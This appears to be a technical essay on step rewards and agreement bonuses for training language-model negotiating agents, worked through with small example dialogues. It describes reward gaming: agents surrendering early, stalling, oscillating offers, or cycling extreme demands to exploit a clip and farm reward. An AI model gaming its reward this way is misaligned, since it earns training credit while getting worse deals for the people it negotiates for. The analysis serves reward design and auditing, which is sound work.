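# Step rewards for negotiating agents, and how cheap concessions and stalling can exploit them

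## How a bargaining agent is trained, and why rewards are added during the talks

In automated negotiation, software bargains on behalf of a person or firm over terms such as price, delivery date or repayment schedule. Large language models can hold a conversation, so researchers now train them to negotiate in ordinary sentences, often against a second language model that plays the other side. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more.

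In bargaining, the natural reward comes late, because nobody knows how well the agent did until the two sides strike a deal or give up. Designers therefore often add a smaller reward at each turn for progress, such as narrowing the distance between the two offers. These step rewards can speed up learning, but they can also reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as giving in early or dragging the talks out.

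### Bargaining over one number

In the simplest case, two parties negotiate over a single number. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, trained a small language model on four problems of this kind: the days a debtor takes to pay, the minutes a disaster victim waits for rescue, the days a patient waits for surgery, and the hours a student stays up past 9 p.m. The negotiator being trained is called the focal agent. The other side, called the counterparty, is usually a language model that stays fixed while the focal agent learns.

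The gap is the distance between the counterparty's opening offer and the focal agent's target, the value it is trying to reach. Long and colleagues cap each negotiation at 30 turns and have a mediator classify the result as accepted, broken down or still ongoing. A dialogue still ongoing at the cap counts as a failure, so "breakdown" can refer to both ways of ending without a deal.

A target differs from a limit, which is the worst price a party would accept. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their training around limits. The buyer has a budget and the seller has a cost, and neither can see the other's figure. If the budget exceeds the cost, the difference is the room for a deal. If the cost exceeds the budget, no price suits both, and the buyer does best to walk away. At each turn the agent writes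 hidden reasoning, a line of dialogue and a formal move, which can be an offer at a stated price, an acceptance, a rejection or an exit. A program can determine the outcome from the formal moves without interpreting the conversation.

Long and colleagues grade a negotiation by its utility, which is the share of the gap that the focal agent captures in the final deal, limited to between 0 and 1. Failed talks score zero, because counting only completed deals would hide how often an agent fails to reach one. In the debt problem, one variant of their agent captured 76.7% of the gap in the deals it closed, but it closed only half of its talks, so its utility was 38.4%. The rate of agreement also misleads, because it ignores how good the deals are. An off-the-shelf model with no negotiation training reached agreement in all 20 disaster-rescue test scenarios but captured an average of 15% of the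 gap.

### Four dialogues

A small worked case makes it possible to compare rewards by hand. A buyer with a target of $100 faces a seller who opens at $200, and the talks may last 30 turns. The gap is $100, so each dollar off the seller's opening price is worth 0.01 of utility:

utility = (200 − final price) / 100, or 0 if there is no deal.

The buyer opens at its target, and accepting a price counts as moving to it. Here are four ways the talks could go.

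| Dialogue | What happens | Final price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both sides move to $150 at turn 3 | $150 | 0.5 |
| B | The buyer accepts $200 at turn 1 | $200 | 0 |
| C | The seller drops to $150 at turn 3; the buyer repeats $100 until turn 27, then accepts $150 | $150 | 0.5 |
| D | Neither side moves and the talks fail | none | 0 |

The last column has two ties. A and C tie because utility doesn't depend on time, even though the buyer in C takes 24 more turns to reach the price it could have had at turn 3. B and D tie because utility is zero at the seller's opening price, so a buyer who pays that price in full scores the same as one who leaves with nothing.

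Utility leaves out the buyer's budget, which determines whether the tie between B and D is reasonable. Suppose the budget is $220 and the seller's cost is $120. Liu and colleagues score a deal as the budget minus the price, divided by the budget minus the seller's cost, and score a deadlock as zero. On that measure A and C earn 0.7, B earns 0.2 and D earns 0. With a budget of exactly $200, B and D would tie again. Utility measures how well the agent haggled, and someone who badly needs the item may care about more than that.

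### What the agent learns from

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the standard terms in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a negotiating language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the model's private instructions, and the action is its next message. An episode is one negotiation from the opening offer to the end. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

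Many methods discount the sum by multiplying a reward at turn t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so that later rewards count for less. Long and colleagues tried factors of 0.95 and 0.99 in one part of their training. Suppose the agent's only reward is its utility, given at the end. With γ at 0.99, the deal is worth 0.49 in dialogue A and 0.38 in dialogue C. With γ at 0.95, it is worth 0.43 and 0.13. Without discounting, it is worth 0.5 in both, so the agent has no incentive to reach it sooner.

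Discounting does not solve the harder problem of working out which messages earned the reward, known as the credit assignment problem. In dialogue C, the buyer repeatedly offers $100. Holding firm for the first three turns may well have brought the seller down to $150, but the later repetitions achieved nothing. A single reward of 0.5 at the end credits them all equally. Long and colleagues call final outcomes "only coarse feedback" because they show whether a negotiation succeeded but not which utterances helped. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to methods designed for single answers, where the reward directly follows the action. In a long interaction, the reward no longer directly follows each action.

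In principle, averaging over many thousands of talks would show which messages are useful, because those messages appear more often in good deals than in bad ones. But each talk takes time and money to run, so designers look for a signal that arrives sooner.

### GRPO and offline training

A reward's effect depends partly on the training algorithm. A common choice for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning and which Liu and colleagues use for their buyer. GRPO samples a group of outputs from the same prompt and scores each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the words in an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains,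 the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others from the same prompt.

Suppose the four dialogues make up one such group, with utility as the only reward. The average and standard deviation are both 0.25, so A and C each get an advantage of +1, while B and D each get −1. When the only score comes at the end, GRPO gives every word of an output the same advantage, so training reinforces the pointless repetitions in C as strongly as the quick compromise in A. It also discourages paying the full $200 as strongly as failing to agree.

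Another problem arises when every negotiation in a group ends the same way. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the sampled outputs succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This would happen to an agent early in training that accepts $200 in every negotiation, or fails in every one. Step rewards can help it start learning, because two failed negotiations will rarely have identical offers at every turn.

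Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a step reward much smaller than the final reward can still determine the direction of learning when outcomes tie. For example, if two dialogues in a group have the same utility and a step reward raises one total from 0.50 to 0.51, the average is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are then +1 and −1, as large as they would be if one dialogue had gone very well and the other very badly.

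GRPO needs new conversations from the current policy at every update. In offline training, as Levine and colleagues define it, the designer instead collects a set of episodes once, and the agent learns from them without further interaction. To save time, Long and colleagues recorded 8,000 negotiations for each of their four problems, with 100 runs of each of 80 scenarios, and reused them throughout. They put one offline update at about 5 seconds and estimate that an online update, with 16 new negotiations to run and score, would take about 680 seconds.

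Once deployed, an agent trained offline gets into situations that the record does not cover, a problem Levine and colleagues call distributional shift. Working offline also gives some protection against loopholes, since the agent cannot search for new exploits by trial and error. I would not rely on this much, however, because an agent trained on a record full of early surrenders that scored well would still learn to surrender.

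### Rewards during the talks, and what it means to game them

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards the outcome its designer wants. In bargaining, these are mostly step rewards, given during the talks. Designers often pair them with a terminal bonus, a fixed amount for reaching agreement. Long and colleagues use such a bonus in a reward function that also rewards the agent when the counterparty concedes more than the agent does.

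Rewards for intermediate steps are also used outside negotiation. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO that gives a reward after each step of a mathematical solution, on the grounds that a reward only at the end "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex problems. Each word's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on, so a step gets no credit for rewards earned before it.

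Evidence that step rewards help in long interactions is encouraging but mixed. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained agents on text adventures, simulated household chores and programming tasks. They found that frequent rewards sped up training, but final performance and stability depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of rewarding turns across tasks with simulated users, including persuasion. Using the raw turn rewards unchanged often left the signal too sparse, and training collapsed. How they scored the whole dialogue mattered more than how they distinguished one turn from another. Neither group studied haggling over a price, where whatever the agent gives away goes to the other side, so their results apply to it only loosely.

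An agent games a shaped reward when its return rises but its utility does not. The agent need not intend this, because training strengthens any behavior that raises the return, including surrender if that raises it. *ELLA* (2021), on agents that follow language instructions, states that designers should aim to keep a run that repeatedly completes an easy subtask from earning more than one that does the whole task as well as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return.

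A designer can use the four dialogues to check a reward against the definition. If B has a higher return than A, the reward favours a cheap concession, because the buyer is rewarded for agreeing or for moving its offer even though it gives up $50 it could have kept. If C has a higher return than A, the reward favours stalling, since the extra turns don't change the terms on offer. If D has a higher return than A, the agent earns more by refusing to settle.

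The comparison between B and D is less clear-cut. A policy that shifts from failing to paying $200 gains no utility, so a reward that encourages the shift meets the definition of one that an agent can game. Yet the buyer with the $220 budget would rather have the item than not, and a designer might reward that agreement on purpose. The reward becomes a problem when it is large enough, or easy enough to collect, that the agent stops trying for $150.

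## Writing a step reward for closing the gap

To reward a bargaining agent during the talks, a designer has to score each exchange of offers. The practice predates language-model negotiators. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (2020), on training a buyer for an electronic market, describes a reward given after every action, instead of at the end, to speed up learning. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards its sellers only at the end, on the grounds that a rule for scoring concessions "bakes in the strategy prior the policy should learn". Any such rule does favour one way of bargaining over another before the agent has tried either. How much harm this does depends on whose moves the rule counts.

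### Three ways to score a turn

It helps to put both sides' offers on one scale, with the counterparty's opening offer at 0 and the focal agent's target at 1. In the running example, the seller starts at $200, or 0, and the buyer starts at $100, or 1. If they reach a deal that gives the buyer a share c of the gap, both end at c.

The simplest rule is a narrowing reward, which the focal agent receives whenever the gap between the two offers shrinks, whichever side moves. A concession reward counts only the counterparty's movement towards the focal agent's target. A net reward is the counterparty's concession minus the focal agent's retreat from its own target.

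The step rewards over a dialogue add up to a total that depends only on the first and last positions, because the intermediate positions cancel, which is called telescoping. Suppose the seller's price goes from $200 to $180, $165 and then $150. The moves are worth 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, for a total of 0.50, the same as a single drop from $200 to $150. If the seller then went back up to $170 and down again to $150, the extra moves would be worth −0.20 and +0.20, and the total would stay the same. This holds as long as moves in both directions count, every turn carries the same weight, and accepting an offer counts as moving to it.

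The distance starts at 1 and ends at 0 in every deal, so the narrowing reward always totals 1. The concession reward totals c, the amount the counterparty concedes. The net reward subtracts the focal agent's retreat, 1 − c, from c, for a total of 2c − 1.

The table shows these sums for the four earlier dialogues and for a fifth, E, in which the seller drops to $150 and the buyer repeats $100 until the talks fail.

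| Dialogue | Utility | Narrowing reward | Concession reward | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both move to $150 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: buyer accepts $200 at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: buyer stalls, then accepts $150 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: nobody moves, talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: seller drops to $150, talks fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The narrowing reward gives instant surrender the maximum score. At each turn, it also rewards the buyer more for accepting a worse offer. If the seller's standing offer is worth p to the buyer, accepting it closes the remaining distance and immediately earns 1 − p. Adding utility at the end only partly fixes this. In a GRPO group made up of A to D, the combined scores are 1.5, 1, 1.5 and 0. The average is 1, the same as the score for surrendering in B, so training neither encourages nor discourages paying the full $200. With utility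 as the only reward, training on the same group discouraged paying that price.

The concession reward ranks deals correctly because it equals utility on a completed deal, but it also rewards concessions that the agent never turns into a deal. E earns as much as A, although the buyer in E gets nothing. If the designer adds utility at the end, a deal earns 2c, and a buyer who lets the talks fail after a concession of p keeps p. Failure then loses half of the reward available from a deal instead of all of it, so the agent may risk failure more than its user would like. This distortion is fairly mild, and of the three rules, this one probably does the least damage when combined with a reward for the final outcome.

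The net reward also ranks deals correctly, and it penalizes surrender more heavily than failure. But accepting a standing offer worth p now lowers the agent's reward by 1 − p, because the agent has to retreat from its target to close the deal. With this step reward alone, an agent facing a seller who has stopped moving never gains by accepting. With utility added, the net change from accepting is 2p − 1, so the agent gains only if the offer is worth more than half the gap. At exactly half, A and E tie. In the GRPO group of A to D, the totals with utility are 0.5, −1, 0.5 and 0, so this time the failure in D is at the average and surrender is far below it.

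All three rules set the reward to the counterparty's concession minus k times the focal agent's retreat, with k = −1 for the narrowing reward, k = 0 for the concession reward and k = 1 for the net reward. A deal earns (1 + k)c − k, and accepting a standing offer adds −k(1 − p). A designer can also choose values in between, such as k = 0.5, which halves the net reward's penalty for accepting. The choice depends on whether the untrained agent is more likely to give in or to hold out until the talks collapse, because a positive k discourages the first and makes the second worse.

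### EmoDistill's step term

Long and colleagues use the net reward. They observe that developers train language models to be helpful and accommodating, which can lead to early concessions in a hard negotiation. They want to correct this weakness, and subtracting the agent's own retreat penalises those concessions. They also want a signal based on the offers, because the language-model judge in their system scores each message, and a message can sound persuasive without moving the other side. The return they compute from the offers is meant to reward behaviour that shifts the gap in the focal agent's favour.

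Their formula has to work in both directions, because a creditor wants fewer days until payment while a rescue coordinator wants the survivor to accept a longer wait. It begins with a signed gap:

g = focal agent's target − counterparty's opening offer

d = max(1, |g|)

The sign of g gives the direction the focal agent wants to go, and d is the unit for measuring moves. At turn t, the two moves are:

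concession = clip(sgn(g) × (counterparty's offer now − its previous offer) / d, −2, 2)

retreat = clip(−sgn(g) × (focal agent's offer now − its previous offer) / d, −2, 2)

Here sgn(g) is +1 or −1, and the clip limits values to between −2 and 2. The step reward is the concession minus the retreat, multiplied by a decay weight that shrinks as the talks go on. The return also includes a fixed reward or penalty for the outcome.

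In one of the debt scenarios, the creditor's target is 19 days and the debtor opens at 152, so g is −133 and d is 133. If the debtor came down to 112 days, the change of −40 would count as a concession of +0.30. If the creditor moved from 19 to 39 days in the same turn, that would count as a retreat of 0.15, leaving a step reward of 0.15 before weighting. In a rescue scenario, the coordinator's target is 90 minutes and the survivor's opening figure appears to be 60. The survivor's offer to last 65 minutes is then a concession of 5/30, or 0.17. The sign of g is reversed here, so a rise counts in the coordinator's favour.

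The floor of 1 in d prevents division by zero, but it makes the reward depend on the unit. Long and colleagues describe the student-sleep problem in hours in one place and in minutes in another. If a half-hour gap is measured in hours, d = 1 and closing the gap completely would earn 0.5, whereas closing the same gap measured in minutes would earn 1. A designer who copies the formula can avoid this by picking a unit in which every gap is comfortably larger than 1.

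The sign of a move is easy to get wrong, as one of the paper's examples shows. A creditor facing a debtor who insists on 79 days moves from 23 days to 20 and then to 18. The creditor describes the move to 20 as bridging the gap, and the paper's paraphrase of the judge's reasoning treats both moves as concessions, the second one as too large. But a creditor wants to be paid sooner, so each move is a harder demand. The formula would score each one as a small negative retreat, which adds to the reward. This is a real advantage of working from the numbers, provided the numbers are right. It also means that the agent gets some reward whenever it hardens its position, which matters once the clip applies.

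### Where the return enters training

Long and colleagues add up the return's per-turn terms over the whole dialogue and assign the total to the focal agent's last turn, with zero at every earlier one. They use this reward to train a selector that picks one of 28 emotions, such as anger, fear or curiosity, for the next message to express, but does not write the message itself. They train it with Implicit Q-Learning, an offline method that estimates how much return each recorded choice led to and then favours the choices that did better than expected in their situation. Training passes the final total back through the dialogue to the earlier choices of emotion.

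The return also helps choose examples to imitate. Each recorded message gets a quality score equal to the judge's rating plus half the return of its dialogue, and the top 25% become training examples for the small model that writes the messages. The judge's rating runs from 1 to 10, while half of 2c − 1 runs from −0.5 for a complete surrender to +0.5 for a deal at the target, before any decay. The return therefore changes the score by at most one point between the worst deal and the best. It will mostly decide between messages that the judge rated the same, which should be common because the judge gives whole numbers. For the last stage of training, which refines the wording, Long and colleagues tried the return as a signal but use the judge's ratings by default.

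The worked examples raise some doubt about which reward the training used. In the rescue scenario, a deal at the full target has a return of 1, but under the formula it should be between 2 and 3, since agreement alone adds 2. The return in the examples appears to be the share of the gap captured, which is a different reward with different weaknesses. Anyone auditing the system would have to find out which one the code computes.

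This set-up leaves little room for exploitation. The selector controls only the tone. During data collection, a large model wrote the messages under instructions never to copy the debtor's exact number and to move gradually, which discourages surrender and large swings. Long and colleagues chose the emotions at random, so no learner was steering the recorded dialogues towards a flaw in the reward.

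Even so, cheap deals are probably common in the data, given how little of the gap the same large model captured in the rescue test. The selector's own choices also differ from the recorded ones. When Long and colleagues replayed 2,104 recorded debt-collection turns, the recorded emotion matched the selector's first choice in only 136 (6.5%). A trained selector therefore produces sequences of emotions that the data rarely or never contain, so its estimates of their value are partly guesswork.

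Using the same formula in online training would remove most of this protection, because the agent would write its own offers and learn from the rewards they received. Bugs that do no harm with a fixed record could then shape what the agent learns.

### Leaving acceptance out of the sum

The totals above are correct only if accepting an offer counts as moving to it. Code can easily miss that move, because an acceptance such as "agreed, let's do that" contains no number. A program that looks for a new offer in each message will then record no movement.

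In dialogue B, the buyer opens at $100 and accepts $200. The net reward is −1 if the acceptance is scored. If it isn't, the buyer has never moved and the reward is 0, the same as for the compromise in A. In dialogue C, the seller's drop earns 0.5 and the buyer's final acceptance has no penalty. The total of 0.5 is higher than the 0 for A, which reaches the same price by an explicit offer. An agent trained with acceptances unscored would learn to concede only by accepting the other side's offers.

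The same fault makes the step reward too low when the counterparty accepts. Suppose the buyer holds at $100 and the seller agrees. This is the best possible deal for the buyer and should earn +1, but the seller has made no new offer, so the deal earns 0, the same step reward as a complete surrender. In general, the error equals the distance that the acceptance closes. The reward is too high by that amount when the focal agent accepts and too low by that amount when the counterparty does.

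Long and colleagues do not state whether accepting an offer counts as a move, and their examples suggest that this matters a lot. In the scenario with a 19-day target, the creditor demands 24 days, the debtor proposes 152, the creditor asks why the debtor needs so long, and the deal closes at 24. The debtor's only stated offer is 152, so the debtor makes almost the whole concession by accepting. In the rescue scenario, the survivor offers 65 minutes, and the deal then closes at the coordinator's figure of 90.

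In a third example, the creditor's target is 12 days and the debtor opens at 159. The creditor asks for 10 days and then for 45, and the debtor repeats 159 and later rejects 45. The log records an agreement at 10 days after four turns, but neither side agrees to 10 in the four printed messages. Either the transcript is incomplete or the program recorded the wrong figure. If the figure is wrong, the reward and the utility for that dialogue would be wrong too.

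The next table gives the net reward for each example under both readings. The figures were calculated from the formula and the printed offers, not taken from Long and colleagues. The calculation leaves out the decay weight, starts the focal agent at its target, and has the survivor open at 60 minutes.

| Example | Recorded deal | Acceptance scored | Acceptance not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, target 19 days, opening 152 | 24 days | 0.92 | −0.04 |
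| Debt, target 12 days, opening 159 | 10 days | 1.03 | −0.22 |
| Rescue, target 90 minutes, opening 60 | 90 minutes | 1.00 | 0.17 |

All three are excellent results for the focal agent, but without the acceptance the step term scores them near zero or as losses. The paper lists the messages and the final agreement among the contents of each recorded negotiation, but no turn-by-turn series of offers. Some program must therefore extract the offers from the text, and the scoring depends on how it treats a message without one. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *EmoDistill-7b*, outlines the training stages and refers readers to a separate code repository, but it contains no reward code and does not settle the question.

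The same problem arises at the start of the talks, because the formula compares each offer with the previous one and the focal agent's first offer has no predecessor. If the code uses the first offer as the baseline, a buyer who opens at $200 is treated as having conceded nothing, and the surrender again carries no penalty. Setting the baseline at the buyer's target penalizes the buyer for the gap between that target and its first offer.

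### Clipping and one-sided payment

Limiting each move to 2 gaps doesn't affect moves between the opening offer and the target, because none of them can exceed 1 gap. Long and colleagues do not explain the limit, but it may be meant to reduce the effect of misread figures, such as a $15,700 debt read as a number of days. In that case, the misreading subtracts 2 from the total reward and the correction at the next turn adds 2 back, so the total is still right.

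An agent can exploit the clip by making several moderate moves one way and a single large one back. For example, the rescue coordinator has a target of 90 minutes and a gap of 30. It starts at 90 and raises its demand to 135 minutes, then 180, then 225. Each step hardens its position by 1.5 gaps and earns 1.5, for a total of 4.5. It then returns to 90 in one move. The penalty for that move would be 4.5, but the clip reduces it to 2, so the coordinator ends where it began with a net reward of 2.5. Honest bargaining can earn at most 1 from the step term for a deal at the target. Seven such cycles would fit into 28 turns and earn 17.5 before the decay weight is applied.

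Whether an agent could do this depends on the problem. The rescue and surgery problems allow it because a waiting time has no natural upper limit. A creditor with a target of 12 days can harden by at most 12 days, which is 0.08 of the gap in the example above. A buyer could do it only by demanding that the seller pay the buyer to take the goods. Long and colleagues don't report this behavior. An offline selector of emotions would be very unlikely to find it, but an online agent that controls its own numbers might.

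Limiting the offers, rather than the differences between them, fixes this. If the code moves any offer outside the $100 to $200 range to the nearer end before subtracting, the differences still add up to the total change from the first limited offer to the last, and demands beyond the target earn no reward. A misread figure can still distort one turn's reward, but the next correct reading cancels the error.

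Rewarding the agent for narrowing the gap without penalizing it for widening the gap causes a worse failure. A designer may replace every negative step reward with zero so that the agent never loses reward for a setback. Under the narrowing reward, a buyer facing a seller who stays at $200 can then offer $150, go back to $100, and offer $150 again. Each move to $150 earns 0.5 and each move back earns 0. Over 30 turns the buyer collects 7.5, compared with 1 for making a deal, and only the turn limit keeps it from collecting more. The concession reward has a similar problem if the counterparty can withdraw its offers, because the agent earns the reward twice when the seller makes a concession, withdraws it, and makes it again.

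Offers do oscillate in practice. Long and colleagues also ran their agent without emotions in the scenario with the 19-day target. The debtor stayed at 152 days for all 30 turns while the creditor's offers oscillated, and the talks failed. A reward for narrowing the gap did not cause this oscillation, but a one-sided reward of that kind would have reinforced it.

The rules of the negotiation can prevent such behaviour altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test in which language models bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart. Offers must stay within public price limits, and neither side may take back a concession. An agent therefore gains nothing by moving back and forth or making extreme demands, but it also cannot withdraw an offer it made by mistake. Accepting is a separate action in their protocol, and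 only an offer carries a new price. Code that computed a step reward from the price field alone would therefore still miss an acceptance unless it filled in the price of the standing offer.

A designer can catch most of these faults before training by running a few invented dialogues through the code with the decay weight and the outcome reward switched off. Under the net reward, every deal between the opening offer and the target should return 2c − 1, no matter which side accepts or how the offers changed along the way. Dialogue B should return −1. If it returns 0, the code leaves out either the acceptance or the starting point.

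## Setting the bonus for reaching agreement

Under the net reward, the buyer in dialogue E earns 0.5 even though the talks fail, and would have ended with 0 by accepting the seller's $150 offer. A terminal bonus for agreement, usually paired with an equal penalty for breakdown, keeps the agent from gaining reward by collecting concessions and never closing a deal.

A small bonus is enough for that purpose. Let the bonus be B, the penalty −B, and the value of the seller's standing offer p. A buyer who holds at its target until the talks fail gets p − B, and one who accepts gets 2p − 1 + B. Accepting is better by 2B − (1 − p), so any B above 0.5 makes every offer inside the gap worth accepting at the last moment. Long and colleagues set B at 2. They keep it constant over time because their decay weight already shrinks the step reward for late concessions, and a shrinking bonus would penalize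 late agreements twice.

### How a bonus of 2 ranks the outcomes

Without the decay weight, a deal that gives the focal agent a share c of the gap returns 2 + (2c − 1), which is 3 for a deal at the target and 1 for a deal at the seller's full opening price. A breakdown returns −2 plus the net movement before the talks failed. That movement cannot exceed 1 while both sides' offers stay inside the gap, so a breakdown returns at most −1. Paying the full opening price therefore returns at least 2 more than any breakdown.

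In the GRPO group of dialogues A to D, the totals are now 2, 1, 2 and −2. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 1.64, so the advantages are 0.76 for A and C, 0.15 for the surrender in B and −1.68 for the failure in D. This reward therefore pushes the agent slightly towards paying $200, whereas utility alone pushed it away. With a bonus of 10, a good deal and a bad one get nearly the same advantage, 0.62 for A and 0.50 for B.

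The bonus does help an agent that cannot yet reach agreement. If one dialogue in a group of four is a surrender and the other three fail without movement, utility is zero in all four and the agent learns nothing from GRPO. With B at 2, the surrender gets an advantage of 1.73, so the agent learns to reach agreements, though its only example is one with zero utility.

When every dialogue in a group ends in a deal, the bonus adds the same amount to each score, so subtracting the average removes it and the agent learns only from the price. A large bonus is therefore harmful in groups that mix deals with failures, which are the groups from which the agent learns how hard it can push for a better price.

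### When a tough strategy is worth trying

Suppose the agent can either take an easy deal for certain or hold out for a better one and risk a breakdown. Write s for the step total of a deal, 2c − 1, and assume that neither side has moved on net if the talks fail. A tough strategy that succeeds with probability q has an expected return of

q(B + s_tough) − (1 − q)B,

and the easy deal returns B + s_easy. The two are equal when

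q = (2B + s_easy) / (2B + s_tough).

Below that chance of success, the easy deal has the higher expected reward. With utility as the reward, the break-even chance is the ratio of the two shares, c_easy / c_tough.

Suppose a buyer can settle at $150 now or hold out for $120. The shares are 0.5 and 0.8, so the step totals are 0 and 0.6. With B at 2, holding out has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 4/4.6, or 0.87, but it has the higher expected utility above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A buyer with a 75% chance of getting $120 should therefore hold out to maximize utility, but the reward trains it to settle. If the choice is between paying $200 and holding out for the target price of $100, the chance must be above 3/5, or 0.6, for holding out to have the higher expected reward, though any chance above zero gives it the higher expected utility because paying $200 has zero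 utility.

| Bonus and penalty | Chance needed: $120 against a sure $150 | Chance needed: $100 against a sure $200 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.625 | 0 |
| ±1 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| ±2 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| ±5 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ±10 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

As B grows, both columns approach 1, so the agent should hold out only if it is almost certain to succeed. If the seller had conceded something before the talks failed, the agent would keep that step credit, and the required chance would be lower. With a concession of half the gap and B at 2, it falls from 0.87 to 0.85 in the first case.

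The actual chance of success depends on the counterparty, which the designer partly controls in training. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a price-bargaining benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated counterparty can walk away from the halfway point onward, but only if the agent's current offer is worse than the counterparty's limit. If the offer misses that limit by 0.1 on the benchmark's normalized scale, the formula gives an 18% chance of a walk-away at the halfway point, rising towards 50% by the last round. The agent can bargain hard within the limit without that risk. With the same bonus, an agent trained against this counterparty would have much less reason to settle early than one whose opponent leaves at the first firm refusal.

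### Trading value for agreements

The same arithmetic can describe a whole policy. Let P be the share of talks that end in agreement and U the average utility. If failed talks involve no net movement, the average return is

2U + (2B − 1)P − B.

The reward is a weighted sum of utility and the agreement rate. At B = 2, the weights are 2 and 3, so a 10-point gain in the agreement rate offsets a 15-point loss of utility. An agent that reaches agreement in 70% of its talks and gets four-fifths of the gap each time has a utility of 0.56 and an average return of 1.22. An agent that always reaches agreement but gets only one-fifth of the gap has a utility of 0.20 and a higher average return, 1.40. At B = 10, the weights are 2 and 19, and the reward is in practice a count of agreements.

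Long and colleagues report success rates and utilities that can be put into this formula, but not the resulting totals. In the disaster-rescue problem, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model reached agreement in 75% of the test scenarios, with a utility of 37.9%. A large model guided by the trained emotion selector reached agreement in all of them, with a utility of 5%. Under the formula, the first scores about 1.0 and the second about 1.1, even though the first's utility was more than seven times as high.

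The bonus alone cannot explain the selector's poor result on the hospital problem. Talks guided by the selector always ended in agreement and had a utility of zero, which resembles an agent exploiting the bonus. But the same large model without the selector also agreed every time, with a utility of 35%. By the formula, its return was 1.7, against 1.0 with the selector, so the selector did worse on the reward as well as on utility. Given only 20 test scenarios and a selector that learned from a fixed record, poor value estimates are at least as likely a cause.

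### A bonus that restores the order of utility

When B is 0.5, the weight on the agreement rate is zero and the return is twice the utility minus a constant, so the first row of the table above matches the chances that utility requires. They don't match if the counterparty has moved before a breakdown, because the agent keeps the step credit for that move.

A complete fix gives a final reward of 1 for a deal and, after a breakdown, the amount that brings the total to exactly 0. The total for a deal is then 2c − 1 + 1 = 2c. In dialogue E, the final reward is −0.5, which cancels the step reward for the seller's drop to $150. If the buyer had instead raised its offer by $20 while the seller never changed its price, the step rewards would total −0.2 at breakdown and the final reward would be +0.2.

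| Dialogue | Utility | Total with ±2 | Total with 1 for a deal and 0 for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both move to $150 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B: buyer accepts $200 at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: buyer stalls, then accepts $150 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| D: nobody moves, talks fail | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| E: seller drops to $150, talks fail | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The last column is always twice the utility, so both give the same ranking of outcomes and the same choices under risk. This holds only if there is no discounting or decay weight and the code scores acceptances as moves.

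It also removes most of the reason for a step term in some systems. If the training method uses only the total reward for the dialogue, as in Long and colleagues' selector, the designer could drop the step rewards and give the utility as a reward at the end. Step rewards still affect training if the algorithm credits each turn separately, because the agent then gets feedback on the seller's concession when it happens and on the lost deal later.

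### What failure is worth

Matching utility is right only if failing to agree is as bad for the user as accepting the counterparty's opening offer, and often it isn't. Kellogg Insight's *Be a Better Negotiator by Having a “BATNA”* (2022) describes a negotiator's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, as what they are left with if the talks don't work out.

Research on automated negotiation usually includes this fallback in the problem. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021) gives each negotiator a reservation value, the utility it receives if there is no agreement. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) uses the same quantity to plan a sequence of offers. The sequence's expected utility weights each offer's utility by the probability that it is the first one accepted, and the reservation value by the probability that every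 offer is rejected.

Suppose the buyer has one offer left, and the seller would accept $150 with an 80% chance or $130 with a 50% chance. If failure is worth 0, offering $150 has an expected utility of 0.40 and offering $130 has 0.35. If the buyer can get the item from another seller for $170, failure is worth 0.3, and the expected utilities become 0.46 and 0.50, which makes $130 the better offer.

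A designer can put this into the reward by keeping the bonus of 1 for a deal and making the total after a breakdown 2v, where v is the value of failure on the utility scale. The break-even chance is then (c_easy − v) / (c_tough − v). Any fixed bonus also implies a value for v. If the bonus and penalty are equal and there is no net movement before the breakdown, v = 0.5 − B, which is −1.5 for Long and colleagues' reward. The next table gives, for each of these values, the highest price at which the buyer should still prefer a deal to failure.

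| Buyer's position if the talks fail | Highest price worth paying | v | Total after breakdown | Chance needed: $120 against a sure $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another seller at $170 | $170 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| No alternative, item worth $200 | $200 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| No alternative, item worth $220 | $220 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| Position implied by ±2 | $350 | −1.5 | −3 | 0.87 |

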